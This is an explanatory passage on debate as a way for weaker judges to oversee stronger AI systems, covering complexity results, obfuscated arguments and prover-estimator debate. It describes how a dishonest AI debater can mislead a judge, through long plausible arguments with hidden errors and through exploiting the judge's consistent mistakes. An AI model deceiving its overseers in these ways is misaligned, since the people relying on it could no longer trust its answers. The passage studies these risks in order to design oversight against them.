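A gatekeeper can also ask the AI for a proof that is quick to check, which leaves most of the computation to the AI. But some true claims probably have no short proof, and there are many important claims that people can't state formally. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge such claims. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which one wins.

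Suppose one AI claims that the office robot earned exactly 6,000 points over 1,024 days, and the judge has time to check only one day's record. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If 6,000 is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total, asks for the totals of its two halves, and repeats the process. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single day, and the judge checks that day's record. For a trillion days, the same method would take about 40 rounds.

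Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can correctly decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who reads a single written argument can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists think is a much smaller class.

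Gumbau Mezquita claims that debate fails because a judge weaker than the debaters must have a blind spot. The proof assumes that the judge decides in advance where to look, but in a debate the opponent directs the judge to the weak point after hearing the claim. The opponent must still be able to find the weak point, and perfect play may require far more computing power than any real system has.

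Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate in 2020. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, in which each step looks plausible and neither side knows which one is wrong. If the argument has 100 steps and one mistake, an honest opponent who picks a step at random finds the mistake 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because that would also reject sound ones.

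Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2023 that an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a much stronger opponent, provided it can carry out the whole argument itself. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses arguments that the honest side can't work through. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

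In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the conclusion needs every step and the steps are independent, its probability is only 37%. The prover can't refute these numbers without knowing where the mistake is. If it picks a step at random and bets that the step is true, it will be right 99% of the time, as the estimator predicted. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake.

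But an estimator could use the same numbers against a sound argument. Raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%, so the outcome depends on differences too small for a debate to settle reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps don't change the probability of the conclusion much. Under this assumption, the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. An argument that reaches its conclusion by several independent routes may be stable, but a long proof in which every step is essential isn't. Nobody has shown that the claims people most need to judge, such as whether a plan for a powerful AI is safe, have stable arguments. The judge also has to be right about the small claims at the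 end of the debate, and a debater can exploit any mistake that people make consistently.
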